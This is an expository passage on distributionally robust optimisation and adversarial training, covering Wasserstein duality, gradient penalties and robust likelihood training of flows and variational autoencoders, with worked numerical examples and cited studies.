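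Many training losses also involve random numbers that the algorithm draws after choosing the example, such as the noise in diffusion training. Let x = 0 and r = 1, let ξ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the loss be (x − ξ)². An adversary who must choose x′ before the draw faces an expected loss of x′² + 1, which is at most 2, while one who sees ξ first can move to −ξ and get a loss of 4 every time. The worst case over the W∞ ball around the data distribution is 2, because Q is a distribution over x alone and x′ therefore cannot depend on ξ. Code that draws the noise and then runs gradient ascent on the loss gives 4. That code solves a different DRO problem, in which Q is a joint distribution of x and ξ and the adversary cannot change ξ.

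Labels need similar treatment. A labelled example is a pair (x, y). If the distance between pairs counts a changed label as a move of length 1, then at r = 1 the adversary can relabel every example, and even a perfect classifier gets everything wrong. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) uses the standard solution, a cost equal to ‖x′ − x‖ when the labels agree and infinity when they differ. Any Q at a finite distance from P then has the same share of each label as P. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) observe in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* that, with this cost, the W∞ theorem gives exactly the objective of Mądry and colleagues. An infinite cost can also confine the changes to a small region of an image, as Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) suggest in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*.

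Even where the theorem holds, a strict limit on how far each example can move means that a tiny change in the data can make the worst-case error jump. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, place three equally common classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), measure distance as the sum of the horizontal and vertical moves, and set r = 1. The adversary can move every example to the origin, where no classifier can tell the classes apart, so the lowest achievable error is 2/3. If the third class starts at (−1.001, 0), it can no longer reach the origin, and the lowest achievable error falls to 1/3. Kim and Kwon therefore base most of their statistical theory on smoother costs such as (d/r)^p, where d is the distance moved. As p grows, this cost tends to zero for moves shorter than r and to infinity for longer ones.

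### A shared budget and its price

With finite p, the limit applies to the average of ‖X′ − X‖^p, so all the points share one movement budget. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) shows that the worst-case error over a W_1 ball is the solution of a knapsack problem, in which the adversary first moves the points that need the least movement to be misclassified.

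Suppose that a classifier is right on four equally likely examples, whose distances to the nearest misclassified input are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. If no example may move more than 0.1, the adversary can cause an error only on the first, and the worst-case error is 25%. A W_1 ball of radius 0.1 instead limits the average distance moved to 0.1. Moving the first example to an error adds 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 to that average, and moving the second adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The remaining 0.025 is enough to move a fifth of the third example's probability, so the worst-case error is 25% + 25% + 5% = 55%.

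The choice between the two also affects which classifier is best. With a limit of 0.01 on each move, all four examples are safe, and moving the boundary further away would not reduce the adversarial error. In a W_1 ball of radius 0.01, the adversary can still flip a tenth of the mass by moving it a distance of 0.1, since 0.01/0.1 = 10%, so a wider margin always helps. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for finite data and a small enough radius, DRO selects the classifier with the lowest training error and, among those, the one with the largest margin.

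To calculate the worst case for a general loss, we put a price γ ≥ 0 on movement. Define

φ_γ(x) = sup over x′ of { ℓ_θ(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖^p },

the highest loss that the adversary can reach from x, net of the cost of getting there. The dual formula is

sup over W_p(Q, P) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ_θ] = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γr^p + E_P[φ_γ(x)] }.

One direction follows from the definition of φ_γ, which gives ℓ_θ(X′) ≤ φ_γ(X) + γ‖X′ − X‖^p for any pair (X, X′). If Q is in the ball, some coupling of P and Q has E‖X′ − X‖^p ≤ r^p. Averaging the first inequality over this coupling gives E_Q[ℓ_θ] ≤ E_P[φ_γ] + γr^p. This holds for every γ, including the one that minimizes the right side.

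For the other direction, let x* be the point that attains φ_γ(x), and suppose that it is unique. As γ changes, the right side changes at the rate r^p − E_P[‖x* − x‖^p]. If the minimizing γ is positive, this rate is zero there, so the average of ‖x* − x‖^p is exactly r^p. The distribution of x* is then in the ball, and its expected loss is E_P[φ_γ] + γr^p, which matches the bound. If the minimizing γ is zero, the adversary can reach the highest loss from every point while keeping this average within r^p. Sinha and colleagues state the equality for any continuous loss and continuous transport cost, which covers cases where x* is not unique. In the two-point example with p = 2, the minimizing γ is 1 + √2, and the formula gives the 5.83 in the table.

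The problem again splits into a separate search around each data point, as in adversarial training, but all the searches now share the penalty γ, which depends on the whole data set. Adding many examples where the loss is steep raises γ, so the existing examples move less.

Kuhn and colleagues prove the W∞ theorem as a special case of this duality. They set the transport cost to 0 for moves up to length r and 1 for longer moves, and require the average cost to be zero. The budget term is then zero, so the bound is tightest as γ goes to infinity. When γ is large enough, the penalty rules out moves longer than r, and φ_γ becomes ℓ_r.

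W_p never exceeds W∞, so a W_p ball contains the W∞ ball of the same radius. The W_p worst case is therefore an upper bound on the adversarial training loss, and so is γr^p + E_P[φ_γ] for any γ. Sinha and colleagues propose using the latter bound on test data to complement the lower bound from PGD. But it is valid only if we can compute φ_γ, which is again a maximum over inputs.

### Training at a fixed price

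The method of Sinha and colleagues makes that maximum easy to find by keeping the price high. They drop the fixed radius, choose γ in advance and minimise E_P[φ_γ(x)] over θ. The duality above also shows what this means for distributions, because

E_P[φ_γ(x)] = sup over all Q of { E_Q[ℓ_θ] − γ W_p(Q, P)^p }.

The adversary may choose any distribution but pays for the distance. This is the penalty form of DRO. With p = 2, each training step works as follows:

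1. Draw a training example x.
2. Starting from x, climb ℓ_θ(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖² by gradient ascent in x′.
3. Update θ by an ordinary gradient step on the loss at the point reached.

The procedure looks like PGD without the projection. The difference is that step 2 has a guarantee if the loss is smooth enough. Suppose that the gradient of ℓ_θ in x changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards with a second derivative of at most L in any direction, while −γ‖x′ − x‖² has a second derivative of −2γ in every direction. If γ > L/2, the sum curves downwards everywhere. It is strongly concave, so it has one peak, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size approaches that peak at a geometric rate. (Sinha and colleagues put the threshold at γ = L because they scale the cost to have a second derivative of at least 1.)

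The loss sin(x) has L = 1. At γ = 0.6, the penalised loss has a single peak, whatever the starting point. At γ = 0.01, it has many peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at one that is not the highest.

A unique peak also justifies step 3, because Danskin's theorem then applies, up to the small error left by gradient ascent. Sinha and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches a stationary point of the penalised objective at the rate 1/√T after T steps, up to a fixed error from inexact maximisation. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has the same rate on a smooth non-convex loss.

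Many neural networks do not satisfy the smoothness condition. The popular ReLU activation, max(0, z), has a kink at zero, so no finite L exists. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst input of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and they recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU). On MNIST, with an ELU network and the penalty weight they chose, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual, mostly because of the inner loop.

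All the methods in that comparison classified at least 99% of unaltered digits correctly. The network trained with a fixed penalty on changes to the inputs was more robust to small PGD attacks than networks trained with the fast gradient method or PGD at a matching radius, but less robust to large attacks. The theory would lead us to expect this, since resisting large changes requires a low penalty, and at a low penalty the inner problem no longer has a single peak and the method becomes a heuristic like the others.

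Fixing the price leaves the radius open. Once training ends, we can calculate it from the average squared movement,

r̂² = E_P[‖x* − x‖²].

At this radius, γr̂² + E_P[φ_γ] is the exact worst-case loss of the trained model. Sinha and colleagues show that if losses are bounded, then with high probability the worst-case loss over a ball around the distribution that produced the sample exceeds this value by at most a term of order 1/√n. They concede that the constants, which grow with the complexity of the model, may make the bound too loose for security-critical uses.

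The radius also changes during training. The adversary perturbs inputs less when the model's loss is flatter, so r̂ shrinks as the model becomes more robust. Two models trained with the same penalty coefficient may therefore have faced adversaries of different strength, and comparing their penalised losses can mislead.

To fix the radius instead, we add γr^p and minimise over the price as well:

min over θ and γ ≥ 0 of { γr^p + E_P[φ_γ(x)] }.

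Without the extra term, minimising E_P[φ_γ] over γ would drive γ to infinity, because φ_γ falls as γ rises, and the result would be ordinary training. With the term, gradient descent lowers γ when the average transport cost is below r^p and raises it when the average is above. The drawback is that γ may fall below L/2 when r is large, and the computed value may then be too low to bound the worst case.

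### Why divergence balls are different

This does not carry over to a KL ball, because its adversary can only reweight the data. Adversarial examples of a finite training set almost always lie at points that are not in the set, so their distribution is outside the ball KL(Q‖P) ≤ r for every r. Conversely, a reweighted training set is usually far outside a small W∞ ball, as in the two-cluster example.

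The worst case also takes a different form. In the W∞ theorem, each example contributes the highest loss in its own neighbourhood, regardless of the rest of the data. In the KL ball, the exponentially tilted weights must sum to one, so raising one example's loss lowers the weight of all the others. The KL worst case also doesn't depend on the geometry of the input space, so shuffling the pixels of every image while keeping the losses the same would not change it.

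With the 0–1 loss, which counts errors, reweighting may not change the chosen model. The adversary can only raise the share of errors from its original value e to some higher value, which increases with e until it reaches 1. As long as the best classifier's worst-case error is below 1, the classifier with the fewest ordinary errors also has the lowest worst-case error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright cite a result of this kind by Hu and co-authors for a family of divergences that includes KL, and contrast it with the close link between Wasserstein balls and adversarial training.

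Some ambiguity sets combine local moves with changes that ignore distance. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball of radius r contains every distribution that we can reach from P by moving all but a fraction r of the mass no further than r. The remaining fraction may go anywhere. For data in a closed, bounded set, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst case is

r · (highest loss anywhere) + (1 − r) · CVaR of ℓ_r,

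with CVaR taken at α = 1 − r. This is the formula for the total variation ball with each example's loss replaced by its adversarial loss. A developer could therefore use adversarial examples as one ingredient of a wider DRO problem, but plain adversarial training would not solve it.

### Small radii and the gradient penalty

When r is small, the search for worst inputs has an approximate answer. Let q be the exponent with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For 1 < p ≤ ∞ and a loss with a well-behaved gradient,

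sup over W_p(Q, P) ≤ r of E_Q[ℓ_θ] ≈ E_P[ℓ_θ] + r · (E_P[‖∇_x ℓ_θ(x)‖^q])^{1/q},

with an error that shrinks faster than r. DRO then amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. The gradient here is in x, whereas training normally uses the gradient in θ.

The exponent q comes from Hölder's inequality. Suppose the adversary moves each point x by δ(x). To first order, the loss at x rises by ∇ℓ·δ, which is at most ‖∇ℓ‖·‖δ‖. Because the budget requires E_P[‖δ‖^p] ≤ r^p, the inequality bounds the average of ‖∇ℓ‖·‖δ‖ by r·(E_P[‖∇ℓ‖^q])^{1/q}, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The adversary reaches this bound by moving each point in the direction that raises the loss fastest, over a distance proportional to ‖∇ℓ‖^{1/(p−1)}.

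| Ball | Exponent q | Penalty, divided by r | How far each point moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| W∞ | 1 | mean gradient norm | the same distance r |
| W_4 | 4/3 | (mean of norm^{4/3})^{3/4} | proportional to the cube root of its gradient norm |
| W_2 | 2 | root mean square gradient norm | proportional to its gradient norm |
| W_1 | ∞ | steepest slope of the loss | only the steepest moves count |

Suppose that half the examples have a gradient norm of 1 and half have a norm of 7. The worst-case distribution in a W∞ ball of radius 0.01 raises the expected loss by about 0.01 times the mean norm, or 0.04. In a W_2 ball of the same radius, the increase is about 0.01 times the root mean square norm, √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, or 0.05. The W_2 adversary moves the examples with norm 7 by 0.014 and those with norm 1 by 0.002. A small p thus concentrates the penalty on the examples where the model is most sensitive,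 while adversarial training, which corresponds to p = ∞, spreads it most evenly.

When p = 1, the slope at the data is not enough to determine the worst-case increase in loss. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the earlier bound, an increase of r times the steepest slope, is exact at every radius for any convex loss that is defined on the whole space and has bounded slope. Usually no distribution reaches this bound. The adversary approaches it by moving a shrinking fraction of the mass over a growing distance, so there are no worst-case inputs to train on.

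If the moves are limited in a norm other than the Euclidean one, the penalty uses the dual norm. When each pixel may change by at most r, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The fast gradient sign method raises a linear loss by exactly r times this sum, so one-step adversarial training and the gradient penalty agree to first order. Weigand and colleagues interpret the one-step attack as a large step along a path of steepest ascent. They show that iterated attacks follow such a path more closely as the steps shrink, at least along a subsequence of step sizes.

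Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, prove the expansion for 1 < p < ∞. They also show that, if ordinary training has a single best θ, robust training shifts it by an amount proportional to r but lowers the worst-case loss only by an amount of order r².

Linear regression shows the size of the effect. For squared loss with a fixed target y and a W_2 ball, Mehrabi and colleagues derive the exact worst case,

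(√(E_P[(y − θ·x)²]) + r‖θ‖)².

Let x be a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let y be x plus independent noise with the same mean and variance. Ordinary training gives θ = 1 and an expected loss of 1. At r = 0.1 the worst-case loss of this model is 1.1² = 1.21, close to the first-order estimate of 1.2. Robust training lowers θ to about 0.90, which reduces the worst-case loss to 1.199 and raises the ordinary loss to 1.010. Changing the parameter by 10% therefore lowers the worst-case loss by less than 1%. Large gains are possible only if the radius is large enough for the higher-order terms to matter, or if ordinary training has several solutions that fit about equally well but differ in their gradients. The second condition is plausible for large neural networks, but it does not follow from the expansion.

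For finite p, the approximation also requires that the gradient grow no faster than ‖x‖^{p−1}. The loss x⁴ breaks this condition for p = 2, so its worst case over a W_2 ball is infinite at every positive radius, however small the gradients at the data are. The worst case of x² over a W_1 ball is infinite for the same reason.

Even for a bounded, smooth loss, the gradient penalty predicts the worst-case increase accurately only if r is small compared with the distance over which the gradient changes. The loss sin(100x) has a slope of 100 at x = 0, so at r = 0.1 the penalty predicts an increase of 10, but the largest true increase is 1. The penalty can also underestimate the increase. The loss 1 − cos(100x) has zero slope at x = 0, so the penalty there is zero, but the loss rises to 2 within a distance of 0.04. A search over nearby inputs could find that increase.

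## Worst-case training of likelihood models

A normalising flow computes its density exactly, so once θ is fixed, its log-loss is an ordinary function of x. If the density is continuous and positive everywhere, the W∞ theorem applies without change, so a developer can train the flow against every distribution in the ball by running PGD on each example's log-loss. The flow then has to give high density to the moved examples themselves.

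The gradient of the log-loss with respect to x is minus the score, so the adversary moves each example against the score, towards lower density. For small r, the gradient penalty becomes a penalty on the size of the model's score:

robust log-loss ≈ E_P[−log p_θ(x)] + r · E_P[‖∇_x log p_θ(x)‖].

Over a W_2 ball, the root mean square of the score's norm replaces the mean. Both versions favour densities without steep slopes. If a Gaussian with standard deviation σ fits one-dimensional data exactly, the mean absolute value of its score is 0.80/σ, so the penalty is larger for a narrow density than for a wide one.

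The approximation is accurate only when r is small compared with σ. With σ = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the penalty predicts an average increase of 8 in the log-loss, but the true increase is 58, because the log-loss of a Gaussian grows with the square of the distance from its mean. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, show that in several dimensions the most damaging move from the mean of a Gaussian is along the direction in which the data vary least. Images vary very little in many directions, so a flow that fits them closely is likely to be easy to attack.

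For balls with finite p, whether the worst-case loss is finite also depends on the model's tails. A Gaussian model's log-loss, ½ log(2πσ²) + (x − μ)²/(2σ²), is quadratic in x, so its worst case is finite over a W_2 ball but infinite over a W_1 ball, as with x² in the earlier example. A Laplace model's log-loss grows in proportion to |x|, so its worst case is finite over both.

The log-loss of a flow can grow much faster in the tails. A coupling flow multiplies some coordinates by a factor e^s, where a network computes s from the other coordinates. If s is bounded and the flow's shifts grow at most linearly, the log-loss grows at most quadratically. If s grows in proportion to x, the log-loss can grow exponentially, and its worst case is then infinite over every W_p ball with finite p. A W∞ ball avoids this problem for bounded data, because no mass can reach the far tails.

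### The maximum-entropy distribution

With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, ordinary maximum likelihood recovers P, but robust maximum likelihood generally does not. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that, under fairly general conditions, the model with the lowest worst-case log-loss over a convex ambiguity set, such as a KL or Wasserstein ball, is the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. They trace the result to work by Topsøe in 1979.

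The proof is short if we assume that a maximum-entropy distribution Q* exists, with density q*, and that we can differentiate the entropy. Let Q be any other distribution in the set. The mixture (1 − t)Q* + tQ is also in the set, so its entropy cannot exceed H(Q*), and the derivative of its entropy at t = 0 cannot be positive. That derivative is E_Q[−log q*(x)] − H(Q*). Hence

E_Q[−log q*(x)] ≤ H(Q*) for every Q in the set,

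and the worst-case log-loss of the model q* is H(Q*). Any other model q already does worse when the data come from Q*, because its log-loss there is H(Q*) + KL(Q*‖q).

The best model belongs to the ambiguity set, although the problem doesn't require it to. It equals P only if P has the highest entropy in the set. Robust training therefore adds as much entropy as the radius allows, whether or not the real data are likely to change in that way. Grünwald and Dawid explicitly decline to recommend either maximum entropy or the worst-case criterion, and note that all minimax methods have their own problems.

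One such problem is that the entropy of continuous data depends on the coordinates. If we know only that x lies between 1 and 100, the maximum-entropy density for x is uniform and puts 9% of the probability below 10. If we model log x instead, the uniform density in log x puts 50% there. In ordinary training, the choice of coordinates doesn't affect which model is best, because changing coordinates adds the same constant to every model's average loss. That constant is an average over the data distribution, so in robust training it varies with Q and can change which distribution is worst. Training a robust flow on transformed pixels is therefore a different problem from training it on raw pixels, even with the same ambiguity set.

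### A KL ball flattens the density

To find the maximum-entropy distribution in a KL ball, put a price λ > 0 on divergence, as before. Let β = λ/(1 + λ), and let Z be the integral of P(x)^β, which we assume is finite. Then

H(Q) − λ KL(Q‖P) = (1 + λ) log Z − (1 + λ) KL(Q‖P^β/Z).

The right side is highest when the last divergence is zero, so the robust model is

q*(x) = P(x)^β / Z, with β < 1.

A larger radius means a smaller λ and a β closer to zero. The earlier formula for the worst case gives the same answer, since the exponentially tilted distribution against the model q* is proportional to P · (q*)^(−1/λ), and therefore to P^β.

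If P is the standard normal distribution N(0, 1), the robust model is N(0, 1/β), which has variance 1.77 at r = 0.1. If the data take two values, with probabilities 99% and 1%, the robust model at the same radius gives the rarer value a probability of about 8%. This would help if the rarer value represented a neglected group of patients, but the model would raise the probability of a corrupted file format just as much.

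A KL ball does not prevent flexible density models from overfitting. The adversary can only reweight the training examples, so if a flow places ever taller and narrower peaks on them, its worst-case log-loss falls without limit, as does its ordinary log-loss.

### A Gaussian model becomes wider

Let P = N(0, 1), and fit a Gaussian model with mean μ and variance σ². By symmetry, the robust choice is μ = 0. The worst-case log-loss is then

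½ log(2πσ²) + M/(2σ²),

where M is the largest value of E_Q[x²] in the ambiguity set. The best variance is σ² = M.

In a W_2 ball of radius r, the root mean square of x can rise from 1 to at most 1 + r, by the triangle inequality. At r = 0.1, the fitted variance is therefore 1.1² = 1.21. The adversary reaches this bound by multiplying every x by 1.1, which produces N(0, 1.21). No distribution with a second moment of at most 1.21 has higher entropy than this Gaussian, so it is also the best model among all densities. Its worst-case log-loss is 1.514, compared with 1.524 under ordinary training, but its log-loss on P is 1.427 rather than 1.419.

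Bartl and colleagues work out the same example to first order and find only half the increase in standard deviation, because they set the model's standard deviation equal to the data's before differentiating. If we hold the data fixed while differentiating, the first-order result is σ + r, which matches the exact answer.

In a W∞ ball, every point moves 0.1 away from the mean, so

M = E[(|x| + 0.1)²] = 1 + 0.2·√(2/π) + 0.01 ≈ 1.17.

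The W_2 adversary gets a larger increase from the same radius because it moves the outlying points further.

Pope and colleagues also obtain a variance of 1.17 from their formula for one round of adversarial training. They model further rounds by perturbing the already perturbed data, so the variance grows by the same factor each time and reaches 4.8 after ten rounds. This makes the likelihood less sensitive to small changes, but it does not solve the min-max problem. If each perturbation starts from the original data, the worst one moves each point 0.1 away from the mean whatever the model's variance, and the trained variance stays at 1.17.

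The ordinary Gaussian fit fails when there are more dimensions than examples, because the data have zero variance in some directions and the likelihood has no upper limit. In *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*, Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018) fit a Gaussian against the worst normal distribution in a W_2 ball around the normal distribution with the sample mean and covariance. Their solution keeps the principal directions of the data and the order of the variances along them, but makes every variance positive. The variances become more equal as the ball's radius grows.

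The maximum-entropy condition also gives the amounts. If the data have standard deviation σ_i in direction i, the robust value s_i satisfies

s_i(s_i − σ_i) = c,

where c is a constant chosen so that the squares of s_i − σ_i add up to r². Suppose that two-dimensional data lie on a line, with deviations of 1 and 0. At r = 0.1 the robust deviations are 1.010 and 0.0995. Almost the entire budget goes to the direction in which the data did not vary at all. Restricting the ambiguity set to normal distributions also keeps the radius manageable. For large samples, a radius proportional to 1/√n is enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence, whereas the general W_1 guarantee requires a radius that shrinks extremely slowly in high dimensions.

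### Isolated training points become blurs

A flexible model of n training images behaves differently. Suppose the images are more than 2r apart, so that the balls of radius r around them do not overlap, and let V be the volume of one ball. In the W∞ ball around the training set, the 1/n probability at each image can move anywhere, but only within that image's ball. Entropy is highest when the probability is spread evenly, so the robust model has density 1/(nV) inside the balls and zero outside.

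We can confirm this without entropy. If d_i is the model's lowest density in ball i, that ball has probability at least d_i·V, so the d_i sum to at most 1/V. The average of −log d_i is then at least log(nV), and the uniform density reaches this bound.

The worst-case log-loss is now finite, which solves the problem of infinite likelihood. But each sample from this model is a training image plus noise. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the noise almost always has length close to r. The model has learned nothing about what the images have in common. A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside every ball, where the log-loss is infinite. If r were large enough for the balls to include new photographs, they would mostly contain noisy images that no camera would produce.

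Other Wasserstein balls replace the hard edge with a gradual one. Vargas and Velasco (2021), in *Minimum cross-entropy distributions on Wasserstein balls and their applications*, look for the distribution in a W_1 ball around the training set that is closest in KL divergence to a prior density on a bounded region. When the prior is uniform, this is the maximum-entropy distribution. Its density is proportional to

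exp(−v · min over i of {‖x − x_i‖ − λ_i}),

where the x_i are the training points and v and the λ_i are constants. The density falls exponentially with the distance from the training points, and the λ_i make each point account for 1/n of the probability. As the radius grows, the solution moves from the training set to the prior. Finding the λ_i requires integrals over regions around all the training points, which is a serious obstacle for images.

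With a W_2 ball, the same reasoning puts squared distances in the exponent. If the training points are far apart, the result is very nearly a kernel density estimate, a mixture of n Gaussians with one around each point and variance r²/m in each of m dimensions. This can be a reasonable model in a few dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions it also mostly reproduces its training data with noise added. Any generalisation in a robustly trained flow therefore comes from the limits of the network and its training, as in ordinary training.

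### When the network cannot represent every density

The maximum-entropy result assumes that the developer can choose any density. When the model class is restricted, finding Q* first and then fitting the network to it by maximum likelihood generally does not give the model with the lowest worst-case loss.

The Gaussian example in the W∞ ball shows why. Among all densities, the robust optimum for N(0, 1) at r = 0.1 is flat between −0.75 and 0.75, with normal tails shifted outwards by 0.1. Its worst-case log-loss is 1.489. Fitting a Gaussian to this density gives a variance of 1.161, but the Gaussian with the lowest worst-case log-loss, 1.497, has a variance of 1.170. The variances differ because the adversary against a Gaussian pushes every point outwards and doesn't flatten the centre.

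Grünwald and Dawid's more general notion of entropy covers some of these cases. They define the entropy of Q as the lowest expected loss that any available choice can achieve on Q. For Gaussian models, this entropy depends only on the variance of Q, and maximising it over the W∞ ball does give 1.170.

Even this can fail for most neural networks, because the theory relies on swapping the order of the minimum and the maximum, which usually requires some form of convexity. For example, suppose P puts all its mass at 0, r = 1, and the class contains only two models, Gaussians with variance 1 centred on −1 and 1. Whichever model the developer picks, the adversary moves the data to the other centre, and the log-loss is 2 plus a constant. If the adversary moves first, its best choice is to put half the data at each centre, and either model then has a log-loss of 1 plus the same constant. This lower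 value is the highest entropy in the more general sense, and it understates the worst-case loss of both models. There is also no equilibrium, because for any choice of model and data distribution, either the developer or the adversary can do better by switching.

Methods that alternate between moving the data and refitting the model to convergence can therefore cycle, and in this example they would switch between the two centres forever. Pope and colleagues find a related problem when the adversary must move all examples by the same vector. Retraining shifts the mean of their Gaussian model, and the adversary can then repeat the attack against the new mean. For N(0, 1) and a shared move of at most 0.1 in either direction, the min-max solution has mean 0 and variance 1.01, but retraining on a single shifted data set never reaches it.

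### Robust log-loss and robust KL divergence

In ordinary training, minimising log-loss and minimising KL(P‖p_θ) are the same problem, because the entropy of P is constant. In the robust problem,

E_Q[−log p_θ(x)] = KL(Q‖p_θ) + H(Q),

and H(Q) changes with the adversary's choice. The adversary can raise the log-loss by choosing data that p_θ models badly or data that no model could predict. Robust KL divergence counts only the first part.

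Suppose the ambiguity set contains all mixtures of two groups of coin tosses. Coins in group A are fair, and those in group B always land heads. The mixture with the highest entropy is group A alone, so the model with the best worst-case log-loss gives heads a probability of 0.5. Its log-loss is 0.693 on both groups. This is the lowest possible loss on group A, but a model that gave heads a probability of 1 would have zero loss on group B.

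Minimising the worst-case KL divergence gives heads a probability of 0.8. The divergence is then 0.223 for both groups, compared with 0 and 0.693 for the first model, but the log-loss on group A rises to 0.916. The better choice depends on whether the developer cares about the total loss, as in data compression, or about how far the model falls short of the best achievable loss for each group. In information theory, minimising the worst-case KL divergence leads to the redundancy–capacity theorem, which Grünwald and Dawid extend to other losses.

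Robust KL divergence is useless for continuous data and a Wasserstein ball. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.2 moves each value by at most 0.1, so the rounded version of N(0, 1) is in the W∞ ball of radius 0.1. This rounded distribution Q puts positive probability on single points, where a density model puts none, so KL(Q‖p_θ) is infinite for every flow. The log-loss remains finite because the differential entropy of Q is minus infinity, which offsets the infinite KL divergence. Adversarial training of a flow can therefore minimise only the robust log-loss, which gives more weight to noisy data than to sharply concentrated data. Both objectives can be finite for discrete data such as text.

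### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder trains on the negative of the variational bound, which we can write as

B(x) = −log p_θ(x) + KL(q(z|x)‖p_θ(z|x)),

where the last term is the error of the approximating network, called the encoder. Since B(x′) ≥ −log p_θ(x′) at every point x′, the inequality survives when we take the highest value near each training example and average the results. B is a function of x alone, so under the usual continuity condition the W∞ theorem applies to it as well. Adversarial training on B therefore minimises an upper bound on the robust log-loss, provided that it finds the inner maximum.

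In practice B(x) contains an average over random draws of z. If the code fixes these draws before searching for the worst x′, the search can choose x′ to suit them. As in the earlier example with random noise, this can only raise the expected value of the maximum, so the result is still an upper bound, but a looser one.

The encoder may loosen the bound much more, because the adversary looks for inputs where the encoder's error is large. Let z follow N(0, 1), and let x be z plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The exact distribution of z given x is then N(x/2, 1/2). Suppose the encoder is correct at x = 2 but gives a mean of 3 instead of 1.05 at x = 2.1, with the correct variance. Moving from 2 to 2.1 raises the true log-loss by 0.10 and the bound by 3.9. An adversary that can move x by up to r = 0.1 would choose this point even though the model's density there is almost unchanged.

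Pope and colleagues cite a 2018 paper in which Kos, Fischer and Song used such points to manipulate autoencoders' reconstructions and hidden variables. Training against such points may mainly repair the encoder, which is valuable if the developer uses it for compression or anomaly detection but less useful for generation, which does not use the encoder. The bound on robust log-loss is tight only if the encoder is accurate throughout the neighbourhood of each example. Refining q(z|x′) with a few optimisation steps at every candidate x′ can tighten the bound, but it adds another loop inside the attack.

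### Experiments with flows

Pope and colleagues tested these ideas on two coupling flows, Glow and RealNVP. They ran PGD on the log-loss, limiting the change to each pixel. They reported the result in bits per dimension, which is the log-loss in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 in three ways: on the original images, on images from a 10-step attack with a limit of 8 (apparently on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale), and on equal numbers of both.

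| Largest change per pixel | Original images | Attacked images | Both | Lower limit for any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | none |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4 |

The last column follows from the volume argument above and is not part of their results. If each pixel may change by up to 8 in either direction, the neighbourhood of an image is a cube with sides of 16. No density can exceed 1 divided by the cube's volume everywhere in the cube, so the worst-case loss is at least log₂ 16 = 4 bits per dimension. Classifiers have no such lower bound, since their adversarial loss can in principle be zero.

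After ordinary training, Glow was extremely sensitive to worst-case changes to its input images. Doubling the limit on these changes from 4 to 8 multiplied its loss by about 6,000, whereas quadratic growth would have multiplied it by at most about 4. On photographs of bedrooms, the loss rose far more slowly, from 2.4 on the original images to 27 at a limit of 8, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the data.

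Adversarial training removed the explosion but raised the negative log-likelihood of unaltered images by 1.3 bits per dimension, or about 4,000 bits per image. Training on both attacked and unaltered images reduced that increase to 0.2 bits per dimension, with almost no loss of robustness. On the bedroom images, the increase was 2.0 bits per dimension with attacked images alone and 0.5 with both.

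Pope and colleagues note that mixing the two kinds of data reportedly fails for classifiers. It can be expected to work for density models, because a model can average an ordinary density and a robust one. At every point the average is at least half of each density, so its log-loss exceeds that of the better one by at most 1 bit per image, or 0.0003 bits per dimension. The trade-off between ordinary and worst-case loss is therefore almost negligible if the network can represent such averages. A single Gaussian cannot represent them, which is why Pope and colleagues find a marked trade-off in their theoretical analysis.

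The robust figures may be too optimistic because PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. When Pope and colleagues attacked an ordinary RealNVP model of celebrity faces, its loss was 14.3 bits per dimension after 10 steps, 17.9 after 20 and 24.9 after 50. The loss was still rising at 50 steps, so 10-step attacks can greatly underestimate the worst case. A low robust loss on the training set also wouldn't show that a model fits new images. The blurred training set from the previous example would have a robust loss of about 4.0 at a limit of 8, close to the best possible, but an infinite loss on new images.

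Robust log-loss also protects only against changes that make real data less likely. Pope and colleagues instead altered images of random noise to make them more likely under Glow. With a perturbation limit of 8, the altered images scored about as well as real photographs. Raising the density near real data counters this only indirectly, by leaving less probability for other images. An anomaly detector would need training against both attacks.

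### Other robust likelihood methods

*Distributionally Robust Parametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies simpler models that predict a response y from an input x, such as logistic and Poisson regression. A Wasserstein ball would require a distance between responses, which is awkward for counts because a change from 1 to 2 means much more than a change from 1,000 to 1,001.

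Their ambiguity set instead lets the adversary reweight the inputs and change the parameters of the distribution of y at each input, with a KL limit on each change. A limit of 0.1 lets a Poisson distribution with mean 10 move to a mean of about 8.6 or 11.4, and one with mean 1,000 move by about 14, so the size of the change adapts to the data. For many standard regression models, the min-max problem reduces to a single convex minimisation, so training needs no inner search for the worst case. The method relies on a formula for the KL divergence between two members of the same exponential family, and a general flow has no such formula.

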